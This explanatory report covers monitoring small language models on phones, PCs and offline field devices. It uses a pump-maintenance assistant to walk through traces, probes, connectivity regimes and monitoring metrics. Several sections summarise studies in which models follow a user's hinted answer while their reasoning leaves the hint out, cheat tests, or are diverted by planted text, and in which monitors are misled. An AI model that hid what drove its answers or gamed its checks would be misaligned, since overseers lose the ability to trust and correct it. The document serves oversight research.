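# Monitoring language models on local devices beyond their final outputs

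## Language models on local devices and what a monitor can see

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most people use such models through a company that runs them on its servers, keeps the logs and can use a second, larger model to check the first. Phones, laptops, vehicle computers and industrial controllers can now run smaller models themselves. Engineers call this running a model at the edge, and they call the hardware, which is at or near the user, an edge device. Running a model this way can keep private data on the device, avoids a server bill for each request and works without a network connection. However, a wrong answer or action may leave no record outside the device.

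A monitor is a process that inspects a model's behaviour in use and can log it, warn the user, withhold the answer or stop the run. The simplest kind, an output-only monitor, reads only the user's input and the final answer. A fuller monitor reads the trace, which is the record of one run: the reasoning text, passages retrieved from documents, tool calls and their results, and the final answer. How much of the trace a monitor can read and how much checking it can do depend on the hardware, the model's supplier and the network.

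### Memory, speed and energy

Memory is usually the first limit on running a language model locally. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training. At 16 bits each, 3 billion weights take up 6 GB. Apple explains that conventional models need all their weights in working memory because flash storage is too slow to supply new ones for every token.

Developers therefore quantize their models, storing the weights at lower numerical precision. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) puts one widely used "4-bit" format at about 4.8 bits per weight. At that rate, the weights take up 1.8 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.4 GB for a 4-billion-parameter one. The model also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text being processed.

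The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* describes how the startup PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to 3.9 GB by giving each weight only two possible values. The model normally takes up about 54 GB, or around 18 GB with standard compression, which is still too large for an iPhone with 12 GB of memory because, according to the company, a single app can use only about 6 GB. In PrismML's own tests, the smallest version kept 90% of the original's benchmark performance, but the losses were larger in image understanding, instruction following and tool use, so an average score can hide losses in the skills that an assistant with tools depends on.

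A language model first processes the whole prompt (the prefill phase) and then generates its reply token by token (the decode phase). In *LM-METER*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran three generations of a half-billion-parameter model, without quantization, on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The newest, Qwen2.5, generated about 17 tokens a second. The oldest generated nearly 23, but solved 17% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5. The models and the phone are old, and current hardware is faster. Still, at 17 tokens a second, a 256-token second opinion from the same model would take 15 seconds, a delay that users will notice after already waiting for the answer.

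Cheaper boards are slower. In tests reported in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model took a median of 22 seconds per question on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. Energy use rises with running time, so a check that doubles the wait also roughly doubles the battery drain. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a set of phone benchmarks, places phones in a class of 2 to 20 watts and counts a model as small if the quantized model and its cache fit in 8 GB.

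A developer can't predict a model's accuracy and speed from its size alone. Khatib and colleagues put 1,531 multiple-choice questions to several models on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a board for embedded systems, and found that two models of similar file size could differ clearly in both. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the rankings are out of date, but the advice to measure the exact model on the exact device probably still holds.

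### What phones and PCs ship with in late 2026

Apple's current model family includes two that run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, stored in flash, but only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. A small component picks this subset to suit the prompt and revises it periodically as the model answers. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) names the iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone Air as phones that run the larger model. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) describes how any script can call it from a terminal on Macs with macOS 27.

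App developers access these models through Apple's Foundation Models framework. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, an app can attach its own tools and swap the model, tools and instructions mid-session. Anyone tracing such an app therefore has to record the active model and instructions at each step rather than once per session.

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano. Google (2026) reported in April that it was on over 140 million devices. *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026), a column in the Japanese phone magazine ケータイ Watch, lists high-end Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp phones among those that have it, along with the Pixel and Galaxy lines. The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 have the model's third version. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes two variants of the fourth, Fast and Full, which Google derives from its open models Gemma 4 E2B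 and E4B.

According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, those two open models take about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB when quantized and run on phones with 6 GB and 8 GB of memory, respectively. The article also describes a demonstration app in which the local model calls tools such as Wikipedia search and interactive maps. Google claims in *The Pixel 11 series*, its announcement of its 2026 phones, that its new chip and the latest Gemini Nano handle on-device AI tasks up to 3.5 times faster, using up to 3.5 times less energy.

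Windows has Phi Silica, a small model for summarizing, rewriting and similar work. Microsoft first built it for PCs with a dedicated neural processor and has since extended it to machines without one. Microsoft's Edge browser also offers web developers a local model, Phi-4-mini, and in June Microsoft (2026) added a preview of a successor called Aion 1.0 Instruct. That month, Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) also announced a more consequential model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which has 14 billion parameters and reasons, calls tools and manages files entirely on the PC. The company promised it for "the coming months". Mistakes by such a model can affect a user's files as well as the text on screen.

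### One question, step by step

A technician at a pumping station with no signal might ask an offline maintenance assistant on a field tablet whether the bearing on pump 3 is too hot and whether it needs a work order. In this example, the assistant has an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 3 to 4 billion parameters, a searchable index of the pump manual, a tool that reads the station's sensors, and a tool that creates work orders.

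Ordinary software around the model handles many of the next steps. It turns the question into a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, compares that list with one stored for each passage of the manual, and pastes the closest passages into the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then starts writing. When it writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and the values to pass to it in a fixed format, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. A monitor can make a record at each handover between the model and the software.

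| Step | On the tablet | What a monitor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The technician's question joins the developer's standing instructions | Both texts, the time, the model version and its settings |
| Retrieval | The index returns three passages; the closest gives a bearing limit of 80 °C | The passages, their similarity scores, the edition of the manual |
| Reasoning text | The model writes that it needs the current temperature | The text, if the model writes any |
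| Tool call | The model requests the bearing temperature, and later a work order | Tool name, arguments, time, whether the rules allow the call |
| Tool result | The sensor returns 86 °C; the order system returns an order number | The raw values, and any error |
| Answer | The assistant reports 86 °C against a limit of 80 °C, and the new order | The words on the screen, or the fact that the monitor withheld them |

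An output-only monitor receives the technician's question from the first row and everything in the last row. The rest is mostly short text, and a full trace of a few thousand tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, so storage is rarely the obstacle. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a local system can log, for every query, the version of the document collection, the retrieval scores, the cited passage and the decision of each check. These records are enough to reconstruct later what evidence the system had and why it answered or declined.

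The monitor should take the 86 °C reading directly from the sensor tool, before the model restates it. The operating system can supply another independent record. Microsoft has previewed containers for Windows that limit which files and networks an agent (a model that acts through tools) can reach, and that attribute everything the agent does there to its own identity rather than the user's.

The reasoning row is the least dependable of the six, because some models answer without writing out their steps, which leaves nothing to record. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer cannot fix this just by asking for the steps, because the request changes the prompt and so may change the behaviour under observation. It proposes having a second copy of the model reconstruct plausible reasoning afterwards, which would be demanding for a tablet that can barely run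 one copy at a decent speed.

### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can also use a model's activations, the lists of intermediate numbers that its layers compute as it processes each token. Anyone who has the weights and runs them in software they can modify can record these numbers. A small classifier called a probe can then check them, for example, for signs of an error that the text does not show. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026), a survey of monitoring methods, ranks activations as the highest-fidelity signal of the model's internal state. Reading them requires direct access to the model, which monitoring reasoning text and tool calls does not.

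Cloud customers can almost never read a model's activations, so access to them is an advantage of running models locally. Storing all the activations would take a lot of space, though. A model with 36 layers and 2,048 numbers in each produces about 74,000 numbers per token, or about 150 MB for a thousand tokens at 16 bits per number. A practical monitor reads one or two layers as the model runs and keeps only the probe's score.

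A person can have a model on their device without holding its weights in this sense. Simon wanted to know how Apple's larger model works, but the licence bars reverse engineering, so he observed from outside which parts of which files his Mac read, how much memory and power it used, and how the model answered. An app developer who calls a built-in model is similarly limited, and can see only the prompt, the reply and the traffic of the app's own tools. Even timing is coarse at that level. Wang and colleagues could not separate prefill from decoding through an app's interface, so they put timers inside the open-source software that ran the model. They could then time every phase, and the timers reduced speed by less than 3%. The maintenance assistant permits all of this because its weights and software are open.

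### What the network connection takes away

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose five regimes for edge systems, from C0 (cloud-connected) to C4 (air-gapped, with no physical connection to any outside network). They present the scheme as a proposal, not a standard, and both work for a company that sells software in this area. They use it mainly to match updates, threats and safeguards to each kind of deployment. They do not list what a monitor loses in each regime, but most of the losses follow from their definitions.

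| Regime | Connection, and where the model runs | Larger model to consult | Central logs | Timely updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: cloud-connected | Permanent broadband; cloud or hybrid | Yes | Yes | Continuous |
| C1: edge-assisted | Cloud in reach; runs locally, with the cloud as fallback | Yes, if the data may leave the device | Only what the device uploads | Frequent |
| C2: offline-capable | Works offline, synchronizes periodically; runs locally | Not while offline | Late, in batches | At the next synchronization |
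| C3: disconnected | No routine two-way link; runs locally | No | Only by special arrangement | Signed packages through controlled channels |
| C4: air-gapped | Manual transfers only; runs locally | No | Only if someone carries them out | By hand |

The steps differ in more than the quality of the connection. C0 and C1 may have identical connections and differ only in where the model runs, but central logging is automatic in a cloud system, while the developer has to build it in a local one. C3 includes one-way links that only carry data in. A device behind such a link could receive a better monitor every month without its owner ever learning what the old one had missed.

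The maintenance tablet belongs in C2. It synchronizes when the technician returns to the depot, which might be that evening or in two weeks. Until then, no larger model can review a doubtful answer, work orders stay in a queue, and corrections to the manual stay on the depot's server. Any check that could stop a bad answer at the pump therefore has to be on the tablet already.

### Measuring a monitor

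Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. A monitor gives each answer a suspicion score and withholds those above a threshold. Withholding an answer counts as abstention, as does the model's own refusal to answer. Suppose the monitor withholds 25 answers, 15 wrong and 10 right.

Coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, has fallen from 100% to 75%. Risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, has fallen from 20% to 6.7% (5 of 75). The monitor also withheld 10 of the 80 good answers, a false alarm rate of 12.5%. None of these figures means much alone, because a monitor that withheld every answer would let no errors through. Risk also depends on what counts as an answer, so relabelling a model's blank responses as abstentions lowers the measured risk without improving any answer.

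A different threshold would give different figures, so researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random bad case as worse than a random good one. A value of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. For example, suppose a check gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

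AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, and a good system makes few of them. If the same monitor checks 1,000 answers of which only 20 are wrong, then at the same threshold it still catches 15 of the 20, but it also withholds 12.5% of the 980 correct answers, or about 120. The technician would see about eight false alarms for every error the monitor caught, and might well switch it off before it caught any.

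## Why checking only the final output is not enough

An output-only monitor is quick, needs little memory and works with any model, so a developer needs a good reason to install anything more. The argument for a fuller monitor has four premises:

1. An acceptable answer can come from a defective process.
2. The defect will matter on later inputs.
3. A local device lacks much of what compensates for such defects elsewhere.
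4. Intermediate evidence, meaning everything in the trace between the question and the answer, reveals defects at a bearable cost.

If one of these is false for a particular device, the argument loses most of its force there.

### Right answers from a broken process

Suppose two pumping stations use the maintenance assistant. It works as designed at the first, but at the second a software fault drops the retrieved manual passages before they reach the prompt. The model there answers from its training data, which happened to include the same edition of the manual. For a year, both assistants give identical answers to identical questions, including a bearing limit of 80 °C.

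An output-only monitor sees only the question and the answer, so if it receives the same pairs from both stations, it must give them the same verdict, however sophisticated it is. Keeping a history doesn't help, because the two histories are also the same. Then the manufacturer changes the bearing, and a new edition of the manual lowers the limit to 70 °C. When the sensor reads 76 °C, the first assistant warns the technician and the second reports that the bearing is within its limit. The outputs now differ, but identifying the wrong one requires the new limit, which an output-only monitor doesn't have because it doesn't read the manual.

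The trace shows the difference between the two assistants on the first day, because one record contains three passages and the other contains none. A fault where the passages reach the prompt but the model ignores them would be harder to find, since the two records would look the same, except perhaps in the reasoning text.

Language models also produce right answers for bad reasons when all the software works. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave models the same questions with and without a line in which the user correctly guesses the answer. (A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning, and a looped model runs each token through the same layers several times.) Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, an open model from 2025 with 1.4 billion parameters, solved 8.5% of a set of logic puzzles without the guess and 56% with it. Its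 score on a set of health questions rose from 0% to 69%. Even a monitor with the answer key would pass all of these correct answers, although most of them depended on the guess. If a technician suggests a cause for a fault and the assistant agrees, its agreement may be no evidence that the technician is right.

A model's reasoning can also be faulty when it has no guess to copy. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) classed the reasoning as flawed in 50–69% of the correct answers given by three models from 2023 and 2024.

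### When the defect matters

Some hidden defects never matter. If a controller's assistant answers the same fifty questions about one machine and the manual never changes, reciting the manual from memory works as well as reading it. A hidden defect causes harm when later inputs differ from earlier ones in a way that a sound process can handle but the defective one cannot.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured how much a model's correct answers can overstate its ability. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from 2024 to answer school mathematics questions without writing out any steps, then tuned it to rely on a hint that contained the right answer. The tuned model got 99.6% of the questions right with the hint and 25.3% without it, almost exactly its score before the tuning. A tester who used only questions with hints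 would have concluded that the model had become nearly perfect at mathematics. The researchers created this defect on purpose, so their results show how much such a defect can hide, but not how often ordinary models have one.

An assistant that adopts a user's good guesses will probably also adopt some of the bad ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026 on 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, though it would presumably have chosen some of those answers without the hint.

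Checking more outputs makes a defect more likely to show up, but even hundreds of checks can miss a rare one. Suppose a share p of the assistant's answers is wrong and the errors are independent. The chance of finding no errors in n checked answers is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 checks without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

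A tablet that handles ten queries a day takes a month to reach the 300 clean checks needed to bound its failure rate at about 1%. At that rate, it would still give a wrong answer about every ten days. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, or ten months. For each check, someone also has to find the correct value by looking up the limit or measuring the temperature independently, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

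The calculation also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. The assistant that never reads the manual could pass 3,000 checks in a row and then fail the first question about the bearing after the new edition arrives. The count has to start again whenever the manual, the model or the tools change.

Pooling answers from many devices helps detect faults that all the devices share, but it can hide a fault in just one. If a thousand tablets together handle 10,000 queries a day, the operator could collect 300 checked answers in under an hour, provided that the tablets report back and someone knows the right answers. But if a single tablet has lost its manual and answers every question wrongly, the failure rate of the whole fleet is only 0.1%.

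Outputs can be very informative when a developer chooses the inputs deliberately. For example, a developer could change the limit to 55 °C in a test copy of the manual and then ask the assistant for it. If the assistant still answers 80 °C, the developer can tell from that answer alone that it isn't using the manual's value. But the developer has to think of the fault before testing for it, and a test at the depot can't detect a fault that begins later at the pump.

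### What a local device has to do without

Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor them as they run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools, at a "significant compute cost". Such a provider can notice a pattern across many customers and correct the system for all of them. The maintenance tablet has none of this support between visits to the depot. During that time, only the technician is in a position to notice a bad answer, and they may miss it because they don't know the correct answer themselves.

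The premise holds to different degrees in different deployments, though. An edge-assisted device can still call on a cloud model. Local assistants also tend to have narrow jobs. A developer who knows that an assistant will use only two tools and one manual can write strict rules for them, which the provider of a general chatbot can't do. The technician may be able to read a gauge on the pump. And if the model's weights are open, the developer can monitor its activations too.

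An unattended system, such as an industrial controller that acts at night or a model that reorganizes files on a PC while its owner is away, has no user present to question a strange result. If it is also offline, a small defect can cause the same error many times before anyone looks.

### What the intermediate evidence reveals

Whether reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor is a question that researchers can test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. A property might be that the model cheated on a task, or simply that it used a particular hint. The company built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

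- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning of why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something that researchers can measure reliably in the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests instead of solving the task. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

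In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A monitor that checks only the final output has even less information than the weaker monitors in this comparison, because it doesn't see the actions. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, where monitorability was very low.

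Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To separate this effect from model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose training compute varied by a factor of 100 and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

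Small models are not inherently opaque, but the extra reasoning that makes them easier to monitor takes computing time, which edge devices lack. OpenAI's comparison does not account for waiting time. Qwen2.5 reached 17 tokens a second on a Pixel 8 Pro, and at that speed another thousand tokens of reasoning would take about a minute.

Better monitors also need more compute. In the same evaluations, larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they had more time to think. On a tablet, the only available monitor may be a second pass by the device's only model. The advantage of reading the reasoning also isn't guaranteed to last, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.

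### Small models that reason briefly or not at all

OpenAI evaluated mainly its own models, which run on servers and can reason at length. The experiments by Wang and colleagues match edge devices more closely because they include six models with about 1.4 to 4.5 billion parameters. One of these is Gemma 4 E4B, the basis for the larger version of Google's next phone model. The monitor had to determine whether a correct answer depended on the user's guess.

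Suppose, for example, that a model solves a puzzle in one of four runs without the user's guess at the answer and in all four with it. The guess must account for at least three of the four successes, or 75%. If the monitor attributes two of the four (50%) to the guess, the monitor's score is 50/75, or 67%. The table gives averages over the five sets of questions in which the user guessed the answer and nobody told the model to hide its reasons.

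| Model | Parameters | Monitor reads only the final answer | Monitor reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1.4 billion | 9% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 3% | 48% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 6% | 56% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 25% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion in effect | 42% | 57% |

The reasoning helped with every model, but much less with Gemma, whose final answers apparently acknowledged the guess more often. The gap was also smaller on three other sets of questions, where the prompt added a condition the answer had to respect, such as a user's preference. Final answers often mention such conditions in their explanations.

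These results don't show that the tablet could do the same. The monitor was a 27-billion-parameter model, far too large to run beside the assistant. The score also ignores false alarms and is capped at 100%, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get full marks. The models tested also wrote long responses. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged about 3,900 tokens per response across the eight sets of questions, which would take nearly four minutes at 17 tokens a second. The experiments support reading the reasoning of small models that reason at length, but a developer might well turn off long reasoning to make the assistant fast enough to use.

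Young searched the responses that had followed a misleading hint for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither, so even long reasoning can leave out the hint. Among the smaller models, the reasoning-only share was 59% for one with 7 billion parameters and 32% for one with 9 billion. The method is crude, because words on the search list such as "source" and "pattern" can turn up in thousands of tokens of reasoning for unrelated reasons, and the search misses paraphrases of the hint. The finding that hint-related words appear more often in the reasoning than in the answer is more trustworthy than the exact size of the difference, because only 0.5% of the responses had such words in the answer alone.

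Even when a model writes no reasoning, a monitor with access to only the question and the answer can flag every answer that matches the user's hint. This rule, which Ferreira and colleagues used as their baseline, can't distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that would have found it anyway. The other monitors they tried did better. The most consistent was a probe on the model's activations as it produced the answer, which worked whether or not the model had written out its reasoning.

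In mathematics, checking the written reasoning could work as well as the probe, because a copied answer often contradicts the calculation above it. Written reasoning was less useful for questions about everyday knowledge, where many different explanations fit the same answer. On those questions, detection also got worse when the researchers moved to a new dataset. A developer who wants a probe therefore needs labelled examples that resemble the inputs the device will receive in use.

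Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether it used the hint. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that such follow-up questions helped most when the model had originally reasoned little. But they helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning before it, and there is no reasoning to see if the model never writes any.

The time and computation a check needs depend mostly on the kind of check. Testing whether the list of retrieved passages is empty takes almost no time. A probe on one or two layers adds little to the model's existing computation, and the small text classifier that Advani trained to spot flawed reasoning takes 5–10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Having a language model write a second opinion takes far longer. The fourth premise therefore holds for some checks on a given device but not for others.

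### The case for checking outputs alone

A bad reasoning step harms people only through the words on the screen and the actions that the tools carry out, so a developer with limited time and battery has good reason to focus on checking those. Output checks take little computation and often need no language model. For example, a short rule can reject an answer that gives a temperature without a unit or far outside the sensor's range. The rule works the same way after the supplier replaces the model. It also needs no access to the reasoning, so a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the answer can't affect the result.

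Process checks also make mistakes, probably many. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), three leading models of the time wrote 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. The researchers labelled each final answer right or wrong and located the first false step, if any. Eight models, including one of the solution writers, then acted as monitors. They ranged from one with 32 billion parameters to some of the most capable available.

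When the monitors saw the question and the solution but not the correct answer, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. If a monitor did equally well on both and checked 1,000 traces, 20 of them flawed, it would catch about 13 of the 20 and raise about 356 false alarms. These physics problems are harder than questions about pumps, but the monitors were also far stronger than any model that fits on a tablet.

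Telling the monitors the correct answer raised the average to 0.796, but nearly all of the improvement in finding flaws came from solutions with wrong answers. A process check is supposed to catch solutions that reach the right answer through a false step, and Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that the monitors improved on those.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false information about which answer was correct. When a flawed solution's own wrong answer was presented as correct, the share of flawed solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When a sound solution was paired with a wrong answer presented as correct, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor marked a particular step in the middle of the argument as wrong. Such a monitor can appear to check the reasoning while mostly comparing the conclusion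 with an answer it already has.

People also find it hard to locate the first error in a solution. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. If specialists often disagree about where an argument goes wrong, a developer will struggle to collect the labels needed to train a small monitor or measure its accuracy.

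These are strong reasons not to have a language model on a tablet grade another model's reasoning and block answers by itself. They are weaker reasons not to check the rest of the trace. A monitor that checks actions already has to read the tool calls, which an output-only monitor doesn't receive. It also needs the tool results, because an answer can look normal but include a temperature that no sensor returned. Comparing the temperature in the answer with the recorded one requires no judgement about physics, and neither does checking whether the prompt included the manual.

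For the maintenance assistant, a sensible order would be to check the answer and the work order first, then compare both with the records of the sensor and the manual. The developer could judge the reasoning text last, and use the result to warn the technician or to decide whether to review the trace at the depot. A developer who only has time for the first two steps would still catch the assistant that never read its manual.

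## Reasoning-path integrity: whether the steps support the answer

Suppose the manual limits the bearing to 80 °C, the sensor reads 86 °C, and the maintenance assistant correctly reports that the bearing is too hot. The reasoning behind that answer can still be flawed in four ways. Each trace in the table lacks exactly one of the four properties.

| Property | A trace that lacks only this property |
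|---|---|
| Each step is correct | The model writes that the limit is 85 °C and the reading is 86 °C, so the bearing is too hot. |
| The steps lead to the stated answer | The model notes the reading and the pump's running hours, never mentions a limit, and concludes that the bearing is too hot. |
| The reasoning makes progress | The model compares 86 °C with 80 °C, then repeats the comparison forty times before it answers. |
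| The text is faithful to what determined the answer | The model compares 86 °C with 80 °C and concludes that the bearing is too hot. But the technician had written "surely it's too hot", and the model would have agreed at 76 °C as well. |

A reasoning path has integrity if its steps are correct, support the answer and make progress. Faithfulness is a separate property. These terms are not standardized, but *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar property called "reasoning safety". Reasoning is safe under this definition if each step is consistent with the question and earlier steps, the reasoning is no longer than the problem warrants, and text planted by an attacker does not divert it.

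A monitor that reads the text can test for integrity because the evidence is in the trace or in a reference such as the manual. It can look up the limit, check that 86 is more than 80 and whether the conclusion follows, and count repetitions, though it may do these things badly.

Faithfulness depends on what the model would have done under other conditions, which a single trace doesn't record. The unfaithful trace in the table could match, word for word, the trace of a model that relied on the comparison. To tell them apart, someone has to change the technician's remark or the temperature and run the model again. The text sometimes contains clues, such as a calculation that contradicts the answer below it or an explicit mention of the technician's opinion, but the absence of clues doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

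Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If the model misremembers the limit as 85 °C and relies on that figure, a monitor with access to the manual can find the mistake in the reasoning text.

### How many correct answers rest on flawed steps

Advani found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers in a study of 10,734 traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered school mathematics and science questions, as well as questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each model worked under four conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt with helpful context, an instruction to critique its own reasoning, and an instruction to verify each step.

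Language models then scored every step as correct (1 point), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). A trace's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average over its steps, and a trace that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed. In Advani's example of a flawed trace, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right because two mistakes cancel out. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

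| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| School mathematics | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Combining facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judges. The main text of the study lists three, whose verdicts on 500 steps had an agreement of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but judges who agree can still share the same mistakes. The supplement lists different judges and a stricter yes-or-no question: does the context fully and correctly support the step? In the runs with helpful context, mathematics problems came with a breakdown of the solution, and Wikipedia questions came with a few supporting sentences. If the judges worked from the same material, they could have rejected a valid step that took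 another route, or a true fact that the model remembered from training.

The share of answers counted as flawed also depends on the cut-off. At 0.8, a trace with one wrong step in four scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a trace with one wrong step in ten scores 0.9 and counts as sound, even if the answer depends on that step. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the share of flawed answers only for 0.8, so it's unclear how much the headline range would change at other cut-offs.

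The helpful context was "oracle" retrieval, meaning that Advani supplied the right material instead of having software search for it. It raised scores by 0.51–0.93 standard deviations on the Wikipedia questions and 0.23–0.43 on mathematics, but made almost no difference in science. The mathematics context was a breakdown of the solution, so the gain there is weak evidence of how much searching a pump manual would help. Oracle retrieval may also affect the headline range, because Advani describes that range as covering all 10,734 traces, which suggests that it pools all four conditions. The rate for plain prompts alone could be higher or lower.

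The study is good evidence that small models often reach correct answers through bad steps. The share could be very different for another model, task or judge, and all three models are now old.

Telling the models to critique or verify their own steps lowered their scores in 78% of cases, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. Advani suggests that models of this size write text that looks like reflection but can't find their own errors. The effect is small, and according to the supplement, the models reviewed their steps within the same response, so a separate pass might work better. Still, adding "check your work" to the tablet's prompt may not help.

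Advani also trained a judge that needs much less computation. An existing small model turns the whole trace into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the software adds seven simple measurements, such as the number of steps. A classifier with about 300,000 parameters then labels the trace as flawed or sound. It takes 5–10 milliseconds per trace, roughly a hundredth of the time a language model needs. On traces held back from training, 88% of those it flagged were flawed according to the judges, and it found 87% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures over both classes, was 0.86.

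This classifier would fit on almost any device, but it probably can't check a calculation. Replacing 0.15 with 0.2 hardly changes the general meaning of a paragraph, so the classifier must rely largely on what flawed traces tend to look like. It was also trained on the judges' verdicts, so it repeats whatever mistakes they made. Advani split the data by trace, and each question probably produced several traces, so the training data may include many of the test questions. A developer would have to retest the classifier on questions about pumps.

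### A second model that judges each step

Wang and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning while the model is still writing it. Each time a blank line marks the end of a paragraph, the monitor receives the question, all the steps so far and a list of nine error types. It judges only the newest step. It is instructed not to flag guesses or self-questioning, because a model often has to explore an idea before rejecting it.

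The monitor's verdict has five fields: whether the step contains an error, the type of error, a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation. If the monitor reports an error, the software stops the model immediately. On the maintenance tablet, a monitor that had the manual passage could stop the model after it wrote that the limit was 85 °C and before it requested a work order.

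A general language model can do this job without further training. Wang and colleagues tested four such models on 450 faulty chains of reasoning, apparently 50 for each error type. Some errors arose naturally in mathematics problems, and others came from attacks on the reasoning model. A monitor succeeded only if it identified the first faulty step. The table gives results for the best monitor, Gemini 3 Flash, and the smallest open-weight one, gpt-oss-20b.

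| Error type | What goes wrong | Gemini 3 Flash | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model answers a different question | 94% | 82% |
| Missing constraint | It drops a condition that the question states | 42% | 50% |
| Symbol mapping error | It turns words into the wrong quantity or formula | 76% | 66% |
| Logical fallacy | A conclusion doesn't follow | 100% | 90% |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic or procedure is wrong | 92% | 90% |
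| Inconsistency | A step contradicts an earlier one | 96% | 90% |
| Reasoning loop | The model repeats itself without getting closer | 94% | 98% |
| Goal deviation | It drifts away from the problem | 98% | 92% |
| Premature conclusion | It answers without the steps it needs | 92% | 94% |
| All types | | 87% | 84% |

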